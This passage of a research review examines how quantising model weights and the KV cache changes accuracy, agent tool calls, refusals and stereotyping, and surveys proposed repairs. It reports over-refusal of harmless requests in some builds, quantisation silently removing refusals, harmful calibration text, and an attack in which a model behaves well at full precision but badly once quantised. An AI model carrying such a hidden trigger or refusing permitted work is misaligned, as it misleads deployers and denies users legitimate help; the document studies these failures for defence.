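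Quantisation lowered scores more on harder problems. With weights, activations and cache at 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost 4.17 points on a difficult mathematics competition but nothing on primary-school problems. The way a model learned to reason may also affect how much it loses. At 3 bits, a model trained by reinforcement learning lost 14.98 points on the competition, while a distilled model of the same size lost 9.98. But these are only two models, and they differ in other ways.

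Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, give the clearest picture of how the number of bits and model size interact. They subtracted the score guessing would earn before comparing each quantised model with its original. This makes losses look larger but is fairer. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 70% to 66% loses 4 of the 45 points it had earned above chance. The table shows the share of above-chance performance that Qwen3 models kept after GPTQ, averaged over common sense, knowledge and reasoning.

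| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Quantisation damages some abilities more than others. At 3 bits, the 8-billion-weight model kept 89.5% of its performance on common sense, but 77.4% on knowledge and 76.5% on reasoning. Kurt found a similar difference with the smallest 3-bit K-quant of Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 77.6 to 68.3 on school mathematics but only from 72.5 to 71.9 on a test of common sense.

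The newest results also show quantisation harming small models more than large ones. Across seven benchmarks, the Q4_K_M builds of the K2-Horizon models with 32 and 36 billion weights scored slightly above their originals. The model with 7 billion weights lost 2.1 points, the one with 3.7 billion lost 6.9 and the one with 0.9 billion lost 5.3. Even at 8 bits, the two smallest lost 1.8 and 0.9 points. These losses matter because people run the small models on phones and laptops.

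A quantised model that has lost accuracy can still be the best model for a given machine. Liu and colleagues compared 3-bit versions of two 32-billion-weight models with a 16-bit model of 7 billion weights, each taking about 14.5 GB. The larger models scored about 17 points higher on a set of coding problems.

Quantised reasoning models sometimes reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that this happened in up to 52% of failures. Rounding changed the model's probabilities most at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of thought. Liu and colleagues found that replies grew longer only at very low precision, especially in small models. The two findings are compatible, because a model can abandon a right answer without writing a longer reply.

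### Long inputs and other languages

Most of these tests use short questions. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) gave five Llama and Qwen models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and asked them to find facts hidden in the text. They also tested how well the models reasoned about whole novels and wrote long answers. Averaged over all tasks, the two 8-bit methods lost less than a point. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ lost 2.7, and BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit method in some widely used software, lost 6.9.

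Some losses were much larger than the averages. On fact-finding in 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with BNB-nf4, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6 with the same method. Losses generally grew with the length of the input. Even at 8 bits, one version of Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on the questions about novels, although scores on that test were already close to chance.

Current models seem to hold up better, at least on simple retrieval. A.X K2 in NVFP4 still found every hidden fact in inputs of 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. But this does not show how well the model would do on harder tasks of the same length. *K2-Horizon* warns that its short benchmarks do not establish accuracy at the 512,000 tokens its larger models accept.

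Quantisation can do more damage in languages other than English. In the retrieval tests of Mekala and colleagues, 4-bit builds lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points in English, depending on the method. BNB-nf4, one of the 4-bit methods, lost 14 points in other widely written languages and 8.4 in Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, for which less text is available. The 8-bit builds showed no comparable gap.

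The evidence is less clear on which languages are most at risk. Mekala and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for languages with non-Latin scripts. GPTQ did slightly worse on them, but BNB-nf4 did worse on languages that use the Latin alphabet. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models at 4 bits in eight languages. In some languages with little training text, and some with non-Latin scripts, the models could no longer produce valid answers, but the affected languages differed between the two model families. A developer therefore cannot infer from good results in one language that another is undamaged, or even that the same language is undamaged in a different model.

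### Agent tasks

An agent works through many steps, calls tools such as a database search or a code runner, and reacts to the results. Errors could build up, but the agent has chances to correct them, so the final score may show little about the errors made along the way.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this most clearly in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*. They had Gemma 4 and Qwen agents handle requests from a simulated customer. In 456 telecom conversations, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, not a significant change. Yet the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls were for actions that only the customer could take, such as switching on airplane mode on their phone. The 4-bit version almost never made a new kind of error, since only 3 of its 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the 16-bit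 version had not also tried.

The score stayed flat because the test allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two, the gap between the builds grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They used the recorded conversations, so a new run under the stricter limit could give somewhat different results. The larger gap still matters for real deployments, where a wrong payment or a deleted file may allow no second attempt.

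These errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task. The Qwen 3.6 models rarely called a wrong tool at either 16 or 4 bits. A high error rate in the original model is therefore a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict damage. A second Gemma 4 model's error rate rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%, which could be chance. The problem can also be easy to fix. When the researchers gave the 4-bit build of Gemma 4 31B a list of its tools and prompted it to diagnose and correct each failed call, its rate of wrong calls fell to 2.9%.

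Quantisation can also change how coding agents work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 115 competition problems, three times each, and let them run and revise their code. No 4-bit build did significantly worse than its 16-bit original. But at 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 17 attempts without running any code and in 10 after running it, while with AWQ those counts were 0 and 25. The lack of a significant loss is also weak reassurance, because the test was small. The 32-billion-weight model's success rate fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ, a loss of nearly a quarter of its successes, and the test had too few problems to tell whether that was chance.

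Quantisation may do more damage to work outside such test environments. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1–3% on planning and tool use but 10–15% on real-world applications.

### Why studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in model size and quantisation method. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the choice of method made a difference of up to about 10 points at 4 bits, while the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models was 27 points. At 3 bits the method mattered far more. Llama 3 8B kept 39.3% of its above-chance performance with round-to-nearest, 67.5% with GPTQ, 73.4% with AWQ and 88.5% with SpQR, which stores outliers separately at higher precision.

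Zhou and colleagues also looked inside the models to see why. Rounding errors can shrink or grow as they pass from layer to layer, and larger models amplify them less. The task determines which weights receive strong inputs, so a rounding error that is harmless in one task can disrupt another.

A suitable method and a large model can together limit the damage even at 2 bits. The Qwen3 models in the table lost nearly all their abilities at that precision, but *GSQ* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, largely kept its reasoning and coding abilities with most of its experts' weights at 2 bits. The method learns which level each weight should take instead of choosing the nearest, and it left the rest of the model unchanged. Losses on long inputs were modest and appeared only beyond 32,000 tokens.

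Some disputes are about how well researchers applied a method. Earlier studies favoured AWQ over GPTQ, but Kurtić and colleagues found the two nearly equal on academic tests and GPTQ ahead on code, by 67.1 to 63.0 on one benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute GPTQ's stronger results to better calibration text and a better choice of range for each group of weights. Liu and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better. At 3 bits, GPTQ did less damage to a 7-billion-weight model, while AWQ did less to one with 32 billion.

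The same model can give different results at nominally the same precision. Kurtić and colleagues saw no loss on school mathematics when they rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with GPTQ (82.8 before, 82.9 after). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a fall from 85.8 to 82.0 for an NVFP4 build of the same model, on a sample of 200 questions. The format, the software or the small sample could explain the difference.

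The "3-bit" label can also mislead, because a model that carries it may use more than 3 bits per weight. Zhou and colleagues cite a fall from 73.7 to 59.2 in the average score of Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ at 3 bits, whereas Kurt measured a fall from 69.5 to 68.1 with the medium 3-bit K-quant. The benchmarks differ, but Kurt's file is also 75% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out at about 4 bits per weight rather than 3.

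## Does quantisation change refusals and social bias?

Quantisation can change how often a model refuses requests, but studies differ on the direction. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found 4-bit builds that refused far fewer harmful requests than the original models. Kaya found a 4-bit build that complied with fewer harmful requests than its original. Kaya also cites Prasad and Pal, who found little change at 4 bits, or more refusals in some models. On social bias, most studies find somewhat more stereotyping at 3 bits or fewer. The usual tests may also miss many stereotypes at any precision.

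### How opposite changes cancel out

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often small models refused 250 safe requests. The average refusal rate barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.6% at 8 and 19.1% at 4, but four of the models changed significantly at 4 bits. Refusal rates rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 for Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 for SmolLM2-360M. No model changed significantly at 8 bits. The two Qwen2.5 models moved in opposite directions, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another, even in the same family.

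Rankings of quantisation methods are just as unstable. Kharinaev and colleagues tested six methods across 66 quantised variants of four models, and Kaya notes that they found no method consistently safest. The best methods at 4 bits differed from the best at 2 bits.

### Where the largest losses come from

Kadadekar audited 45 quantised builds of six models, with up to about 7 billion weights, to test whether a developer could skip safety tests on a quantised model that still writes well. Most were K-quants and similar files for llama.cpp, at 2 to 8 bits, and 11 were 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Nine builds had a refusal rate for harmful requests at least 10 points below the original model's, although their quality score, which compares a model's text with a reference answer, had fallen by less than 2 points or had risen. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds. The worst was a GPTQ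 build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68.2 points while its quality score rose by 8.5.

That rise is a reason to doubt the quality score, since rounding a small model is unlikely to improve it so much. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them both by matching typical phrases and with an AI judge. The judge's largest change for any GPTQ build was 51.4 points, so the 68.2 presumably comes from phrase matching. Phrase matching misses refusals in unusual words, and Kadadekar found that the damaged builds opened their refusals in more varied ways. One of the nine is a 3-bit build with a loss of 13.6 points, but the judge's labels showed no change above 8.2 points in any build of that format. The very large losses are probably real, because the judge's labels also showed a change of 56.8 points in an AWQ build, and a second AI judge agreed with the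 first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels.

Refusals changed much less in the llama.cpp files. By the judge's scoring, the change was at most 2.7 points at 4 bits and above, 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 points at 2 bits.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found large losses, but their study mixes the effect of rounding with that of further training. They quantised two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with four methods. AWQ only rounds the weights, while AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also train the model on additional text. The original Llama model gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage for its quantised builds when the additional text was harmless. The last column shows the results after the researchers' proposed repair.

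| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 12.4 |

For the three methods that include training, most of the damage was present at 8 bits, where rounding is slight, and going down to 4 bits added less than 2 points. This suggests that the training did much of the harm. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that even slight fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Training cannot explain the AWQ results, though, so rounding seems to have done some damage as well. Below 4 bits, every method became clearly less safe.

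One comparison in the study is misleading because its two figures come from different sampling settings. The 4-bit AWQ build gave harmful answers to 42.4% of requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. With the settings used for the AWQ build, the original's rate was 25.1%, so the increase was about 17 percentage points rather than 42.

The text used during quantisation can do far more harm than the rounding. When Chen and colleagues included a few harmful examples in it, the 4-bit Llama builds made with the three training methods gave harmful answers to 71% to 85% of requests. Egashira and colleagues, cited by both Kaya and Kadadekar, showed that an attacker can also exploit the rounding itself. The attacker prepares a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantises it, so testing the original would not reveal the problem.

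### Two opposite shifts at 4 bits

Kaya tested whether ordinary 4-bit rounding has an effect by itself, without any training. The study compares builds of three chat models with 3–4 billion weights, and Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting data for them. In one test, the reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, and Kaya checked whether the model would continue. In the other, the model received disguised harmful requests and wrote the whole reply itself.

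- Qwen2.5-3B carried on with a harmful reply in 18.0% of 562 cases at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. It showed no significant change on the disguised requests.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 disguised requests at 16 bits and only 34.8% at 4 bits. It did not change on the replies that had already begun.
- Qwen3-4B did not change significantly on either test, after correction for the number of tests.

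The 8-bit builds, Kaya's baseline, showed no clear net shift on the first test (between −1.2 and +0.7 points). At 4 bits, about 18% of the labels changed for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Two randomly sampled runs of the same 16-bit model disagreed on a similar share of prompts (15–19%), so only the net shifts are evidence that quantisation had an effect.

At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests written in the same disguised style (15.2%, compared with 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests stayed about the same. Kaya did not plan the comparison of disguised harmless requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

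The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. An AI judge's labels gave 6.2 points, but Kaya's own gave 19.4, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Most replies hit the 128-token limit, often just after the model had begun to comply. Kaya counted such replies as harmful, whereas the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. Both sets of labels show a shift in the same direction.

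### Does the exact rounding error matter?

A 4-bit build differs from its original by a small error in every weight. Any errors of that size might have changed refusals in the same way, so Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors to the 16-bit models and comparing the results with those of real rounding.

Suppose rounding moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.10, an error of −0.02. Reversing that error gives 0.14, halving it gives 0.11 and doubling it gives 0.08. Kaya applied each of these changes to all the weights that the 4-bit build rounds. Kaya also made three versions with the real errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three with the errors replaced by random noise of the same overall size. The table shows how much each version changed the rate of harmful replies, in percentage points.

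| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, replies already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| The real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

In both models, a larger dose of the real error produced a larger shift, and reversing the error reversed the estimated direction. Shuffled and random errors produced shifts that averaged near zero. Kaya concludes that the direction depends on the specific rounding error, not just on its size. This would explain why audits disagree even about a single model, because two 4-bit builds of the same model contain different errors.

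The conclusion is less secure for Llama-3.2-3B. Individual artificial errors moved it by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, nearly half the real shift. Six artificial errors per model are too few to show how unusual the real one was. Each mirror-image result could be chance on its own, although both differ clearly from those for the real error.

Results from other 4-bit methods also suggest that the details of the quantisation method matter. AWQ produced almost the same shift in Qwen2.5-3B as simple rounding did (+4.8 points) but none in Llama-3.2-3B. The popular Q4_K_M format from llama.cpp shifted neither model significantly. It uses 5 bits per weight, but simple rounding at 5 bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points, so the extra memory does not explain the difference.

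The loss in text prediction also didn't show which builds had changed. MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other format did, but left its rate of harmful replies almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Instead, in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, the model failed to stop and wrote an imaginary next message from the user. With half the real quantisation error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied with 5.8 points fewer of the disguised requests, although its average probability for each token of the original's replies fell by only about 0.5%. A routine quality check would probably miss a drop that small.

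Looking inside the model does not yet help much either. Earlier research found a pattern in a chat model's internal activity, called the refusal direction, that largely controls whether it refuses. Kaya found that real rounding error moved both models along this direction as expected, but several builds whose behaviour stayed the same also moved along it. Kadadekar found the direction almost intact in every AWQ and GPTQ build tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The neurons most active in telling harmful from harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but in safe and unsafe builds alike.

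Kaya's study is narrow. It covers three small models, each of which gave one short reply per prompt and always chose the most probable token. One person labelled the replies, and only for the first test. The AI judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as one of the models it judged. The results show that ordinary 4-bit rounding can increase or decrease refusals, but not how often this happens or whether it happens in models a hundred times larger.

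### Stereotypes and unequal treatment

Refusal tests are a poor measure of social bias, which can appear in answers to ordinary questions. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest studies of this bias in quantised models, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. They quantised four models with 8 or 14 billion weights in seven ways, at 3, 4 and 8 bits, and tested them on stereotypes, unequal decisions, toxic language and tone.

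One of their tests uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two people did something wrong. The correct answer is that there's no way to tell, and the bias score measures how far the model's answers follow a stereotype instead. With AWQ, the score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.8 to 5.7 at 8 bits, 7.0 at 4 bits and 13.0 at 3 bits. Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.2 before quantisation, 1.6 at 4 bits and 2.2 at 3 bits. At 3 bits the Llama model also lost 20.5 points on a general knowledge exam, so its bias could be part of a general loss of ability. But at 4 bits its exam score rose slightly, so a general loss of ability can't explain the increase in bias at that level.

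Tests that use only a model's probabilities gave the opposite impression. They record whether the model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or its reverse. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotype in 66.7% of one set of pairs, down from 73.4% before quantisation. This looks like an improvement, since an unbiased model would score 50%, but Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the quantised models had become less certain rather than less biased, because they gave lower probabilities to both kinds of sentence.

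On a test designed to draw out toxic text, the share of toxic continuations from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88.9% to 52.4% when the model was quantised to 3 bits. Heavily quantised models also gave fewer useful answers, so part of the drop may have occurred only because they followed the instructions less well.

The results for individual groups are mostly reassuring. Quantisation rarely affected which category (gender, race or religion) had the most bias, and the gap in accuracy between sentences about men and about women usually changed by less than 3 points. On the unanswerable questions, however, bias about religion increased significantly in all four models, and bias about gender increased significantly in the two non-reasoning models.

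Some of the fairness results look like noise. In one test, the model predicts people's incomes, and the gap is the difference between how often it predicts a high income for men and for women. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 6.1 points at 16 bits, 13.8 with GPTQ at 8 bits and 0.2 with GPTQ at 4 bits. There is no obvious reason why 8-bit rounding would more than double the gap and coarser rounding nearly remove it. The test has only 200 prompts, so a few changed answers can move the result by several points. Marcuzzi and colleagues also ran each test only once and left out refusals and empty answers. Quantised models failed to answer more often, so the scores before and after quantisation cover somewhat different questions.

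Averages can hide changes in bias just as they hide changes in refusals. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) cites a study by Hua and colleagues in which changed answers cancelled out overall, even though results changed substantially for particular groups. It also cites Rath and Maliakkal, who found that 3-bit quantisation made 6–21% of previously unbiased answers stereotypical. That figure counts changes in one direction only, so it does not show how much total bias increased.

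Quantisation may do more damage in languages other than English. Ferrara reports that Al Hakim and colleagues found the worst damage outside English. Their study tested fairness in five European languages, including Turkish, and safety in English, Korean and Arabic. Marcuzzi and colleagues worked mainly in English, so their reassuring results for social groups may not hold in other languages.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

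Ferrara's experiments compare short tests with open-ended ones. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, in builds labelled 4-bit, 2-bit and 1-bit. Ferrara measured the files at an average of 5.2, 2.8 and 1.1 bits per weight. The open-ended test uses 320 everyday requests in eight languages that could elicit a stereotype but don't ask for one, such as advice on running a workshop in Lisbon and Havana. An AI judge decides whether each reply endorses a stereotype. Ferrara used two judges, a small model from the Qwen family and an independent model, Claude Sonnet 5. A second open-ended test with different prompts served as a check. All figures in the table are percentages.

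| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses directly harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Right answer to unanswerable bias questions | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotype in open answers, independent judge | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotype in open answers, Qwen judge | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Bias on second open test, independent judge | not run | 13.5 | 23.0 | 37.6 |
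| Bias on second open test, Qwen judge | not run | 3.5 | 21.9 | 24.9 |

The table shows more clearly that multiple-choice tests can miss bias than that compression increases it. A model can score almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions about bias and still, according to the independent judge, include a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. But Ferrara did not run the open-ended tests at 16 bits, so the results don't show whether the original model would also have scored 24%. The paper's conclusion that open-ended answers grow "markedly more biased" therefore goes beyond its main result.

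The trend across the quantised builds depends on the judge. With the independent judge, the rate rose by about 3 points between 5.2 and 2.8 bits and did not rise further at lower bit counts. With the Qwen judge, the rate nearly doubled, but from a much lower level, and on a smaller sample that judge's labels were unrelated to those of two independent judges. In a separate comparison of five model families, every change between 8 and 2 bits was small enough to be due to chance. Ferrara accepts in a newspaper-style summary of the work that a steady increase with compression is the less certain claim.

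The best evidence for a real effect comes from the second open-ended test, where scores from both judges rose clearly between 5.2 and 2.8 bits. The result at about 1 bit is harder to interpret because it comes from a separately built low-bit model. On the first open-ended test, the independent judge's scores for a second model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 27.6% for the 4-bit build to 31.7% for the 2-bit build. These results suggest that very heavy compression may well increase stereotyping. They don't show the effect of going from 16 bits to 4, the compression used for most deployed models.

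Ferrara also lists 48 requests on which the 1-bit build endorsed a stereotype and the 4-bit build never did. The list leaves out any requests on which the reverse happened, so it cannot show a net increase. Some of the labels are also doubtful. An independent judge found no biased content in 10 of the 48 replies. It did find bias in a reply to a user who wanted a speech praising the dedication of a team that included colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador. The model had written that these colleagues had shown unwavering dedication, which is more or less what the user had asked for.

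### Why some behaviour might survive rounding

Ferrara offers a theory of why refusals would hold up better than open-ended answers. Each behaviour has a margin *m*, the lead of the acceptable continuation over the unacceptable one. Rounding adds an error of typical size *σ* to that lead, and *σ* doubles with each bit removed. If the error is random, then

chance that the behaviour changes = Φ(−*m* / *σ*),

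where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose *σ* is 1 at 4 bits. A refusal with a margin of 2 then has a 2.3% chance of changing, while a neutral answer with a margin of 0.5 has a 31% chance. At 3 bits, *σ* is 2 and the chances are 16% and 40%. Ferrara suggests that safety training gives refusals wide margins because it rewards them directly, but does much less for the habit of leaving stereotypes out of ordinary advice.

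The theory fits the large model that Ferrara tested, whose refusals hardly changed even at about 1 bit. It fits smaller models less well, since some in Kadadekar's audit lost most of their refusals at 4 bits. It also treats rounding as random noise, whereas Kaya found that the real error pushed refusals in a particular direction. In a study by Razan and Shivam, which Kaya cites, the original model's weakest refusals were the ones that broke, as the theory predicts, but real 4-bit error broke more of them than random noise would have.

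Ferrara also argues that quantisation may damage behaviours that never come up in the calibration text, which usually consists of code and ordinary chat, because the method does not specifically preserve the weights behind them. This is plausible, but Ferrara did not test it by adding relevant prompts to the calibration text and quantising the model again. It also cannot fully explain changes in refusals, because simple rounding uses no calibration text and still shifted refusals in two of Kaya's models.

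### Repairs and their costs

Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair: patching the model after quantisation, keeping the most important weights at high precision, and taking safety into account while rounding.

Q-resafe, the method of Chen and colleagues, is a patch. It works as follows.

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantised model. Mark the original's reply as preferred and the quantised model's reply as rejected.
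2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's predictions. Select the highest-scoring weights as critical to safety.
3. Train only those weights, so that the preferred replies become more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and round the changes to the low-precision format.
4. Repeat the scoring from time to time, because the critical weights change during training.

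The training step uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation. For each reply, define the gain as ln(new probability / old probability). The training then minimises

loss = −ln *S*(*β* × (gain of preferred reply − gain of rejected reply)),

where *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and *β* sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls as the gap between the two gains widens. Nobody has to label the replies, because the method simply assumes that the original's are better. It therefore copies the original's faults too.

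On Llama 2 7B, the Q-resafe patch cut a 4-bit build's rate of harmful answers from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours. There is less support for the idea that only a few weights need to change, because the standard setting trains 60% of them, and training only the top 20% left the rate at 13.9%. On one 4-bit build, ordinary preference training and Q-resafe both reached 2.4%, but ordinary training took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2, so selecting weights mainly saves computation. At 2 bits, the patched model still gave harmful answers to 12.4% of requests.

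The evidence comes from two small, old models. Chen and colleagues used two general chat benchmarks to check that the patched models remained useful, but these might not reveal a rise in refusals of harmless requests. Any repair that trains a model on safe replies risks causing such a rise, and Kaya's result for Llama-3.2-3B shows that fewer harmful answers can come with more needless refusals.

Chen and colleagues also tested protection without any training. They identified the critical weights in the original model, kept them at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Under the sampling settings that did the most harm to the AWQ build of Llama 2 7B, the original gave harmful answers to 25.1% of requests, the AWQ build to 42.4% and the protected build to 25.0%. For Gemma 7B the figures were 10.4%, 17.9% and 11.1%. Protection reversed nearly all of the increase, but it uses memory. Every 10% of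 the weights kept at 16 bits raises the average by 1.2 bits per weight. At 60%, the share used in the patching experiments, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and take more space than an 8-bit build. Al Hakim and colleagues also protect critical weights, aiming to preserve fairness as well as safety.

Alignment-aware quantisation would avoid the damage by having the software consider refusals when it chooses the rounded values. Chen and colleagues see building a version of this into quantisation-aware training as a promising next step. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes a related correction that moves the quantised weights back towards combinations of values associated with safe behaviour.

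The only remedy Ferrara tested for stereotypes was letting the model reason before answering. This cut the rate at which Qwen3.6-27B endorsed stereotypes from 4.2% to 2.3% at 4 bits and from 7.8% to 3.0% at 1 bit. The 4-bit build of Gemma 4 31B endorsed a stereotype in 18 of 480 answers with or without reasoning. These figures come from the Qwen judge, so they are weak evidence even for the model that improved.

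A deployer can also choose a safer format from the start. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. At 8 bits, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 74 GB instead of 39 GB, leaving little room for the KV cache on an 80 GB GPU. At around 4 bits, Q4_K_M has the best record in these studies. It shifted neither of the two models on which Kaya tried it, and in Kadadekar's audit, refusals as scored by the judge changed by at most 2.7 points in all six Q4_K_M builds. Kadadekar still rejected one of those builds after the full set of safety checks, and recommends direct safety tests for every format.

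Kadadekar also built a screen that takes less work than full testing, to decide which builds need it. The screen measures how much a model's refusals have changed in their openings and length. It flagged all nine builds with hidden losses and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. A simple comparison of refusal rates caught eight of those ten. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on these same builds, and says it needs recalibrating before anyone uses it on others.

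## Can a model's behaviour change through serving settings alone?

The operator serving a model can change its behaviour without altering its weights, for example by storing the KV cache with fewer bits, compressing long inputs before the model processes them, or raising the temperature. Behaviour also depends on the chat template (the fixed format that marks where each message begins and who wrote it) and on the software and chips that do the arithmetic. In experiments, some of these changes have removed most of a model's refusals. Users usually cannot see that such changes have been made.

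### Rounding the KV cache

The KV cache grows with the length of a conversation, and for long inputs it can take up most of the memory in use. Xu and colleagues describe rounding the cache as standard in three widely used serving programs, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang. They tested the effect on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits. The table gives the share of refusals lost (the conditional flip rate) for their nine main models on 520 harmful requests, before and after a proposed repair.

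| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost | Repair | Lost after repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Smaller groups | 7.3% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.2% | Smaller groups | 4.2% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.8% | Smaller groups | 0.2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | Smaller groups | 7.6% | 3% |
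| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% | 47% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% | Smaller groups | 5.4% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Smaller groups | 2.7% | 3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% | Smaller groups | 2.5% | 3% |

No bit width was safe for every model, and refusals often fell sharply from one bit width to the next. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2. Larger models withstood more compression, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4% at 2 bits. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, did not reliably predict these losses. It barely changed for Mistral-7B at 4 bits, even though the model lost refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B predicted text much worse at 3 bits but lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

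A model that stops refusing a harmful request may still not give a useful answer. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so at 4 bits the model was probably too damaged to be much help with anything. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%. Mistral-7B is more worrying because it still wrote normally.

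Most of these tests simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with two real 8-bit cache formats. The model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one format and 7.1% with the other, compared with only 0.2% in the simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit rounding. The worse format uses one bit for the sign and five to cover a wide range, which leaves two for precision. Between 1 and 2, it can store only 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. An operator who reads that "8-bit" is safe for weights could easily choose this format for the cache.

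Xu and colleagues' explanation is again the outlier problem. A few channels in each layer's cache have a much wider range than the rest. Suppose one channel runs from −8 to 8, and another, which matters for refusals, runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If they share a 4-bit scale, the step is 16/15, or about 1.07, and every value in the second channel rounds to either −0.53 or 0.53. With its own scale, the second channel would have steps of 0.07. Separate scales help less in models where the channels that matter for refusals are themselves the outliers.

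Their procedure for choosing a repair takes about 35 GPU-minutes and needs no training.

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time and count lost refusals on at least 50 prompts.
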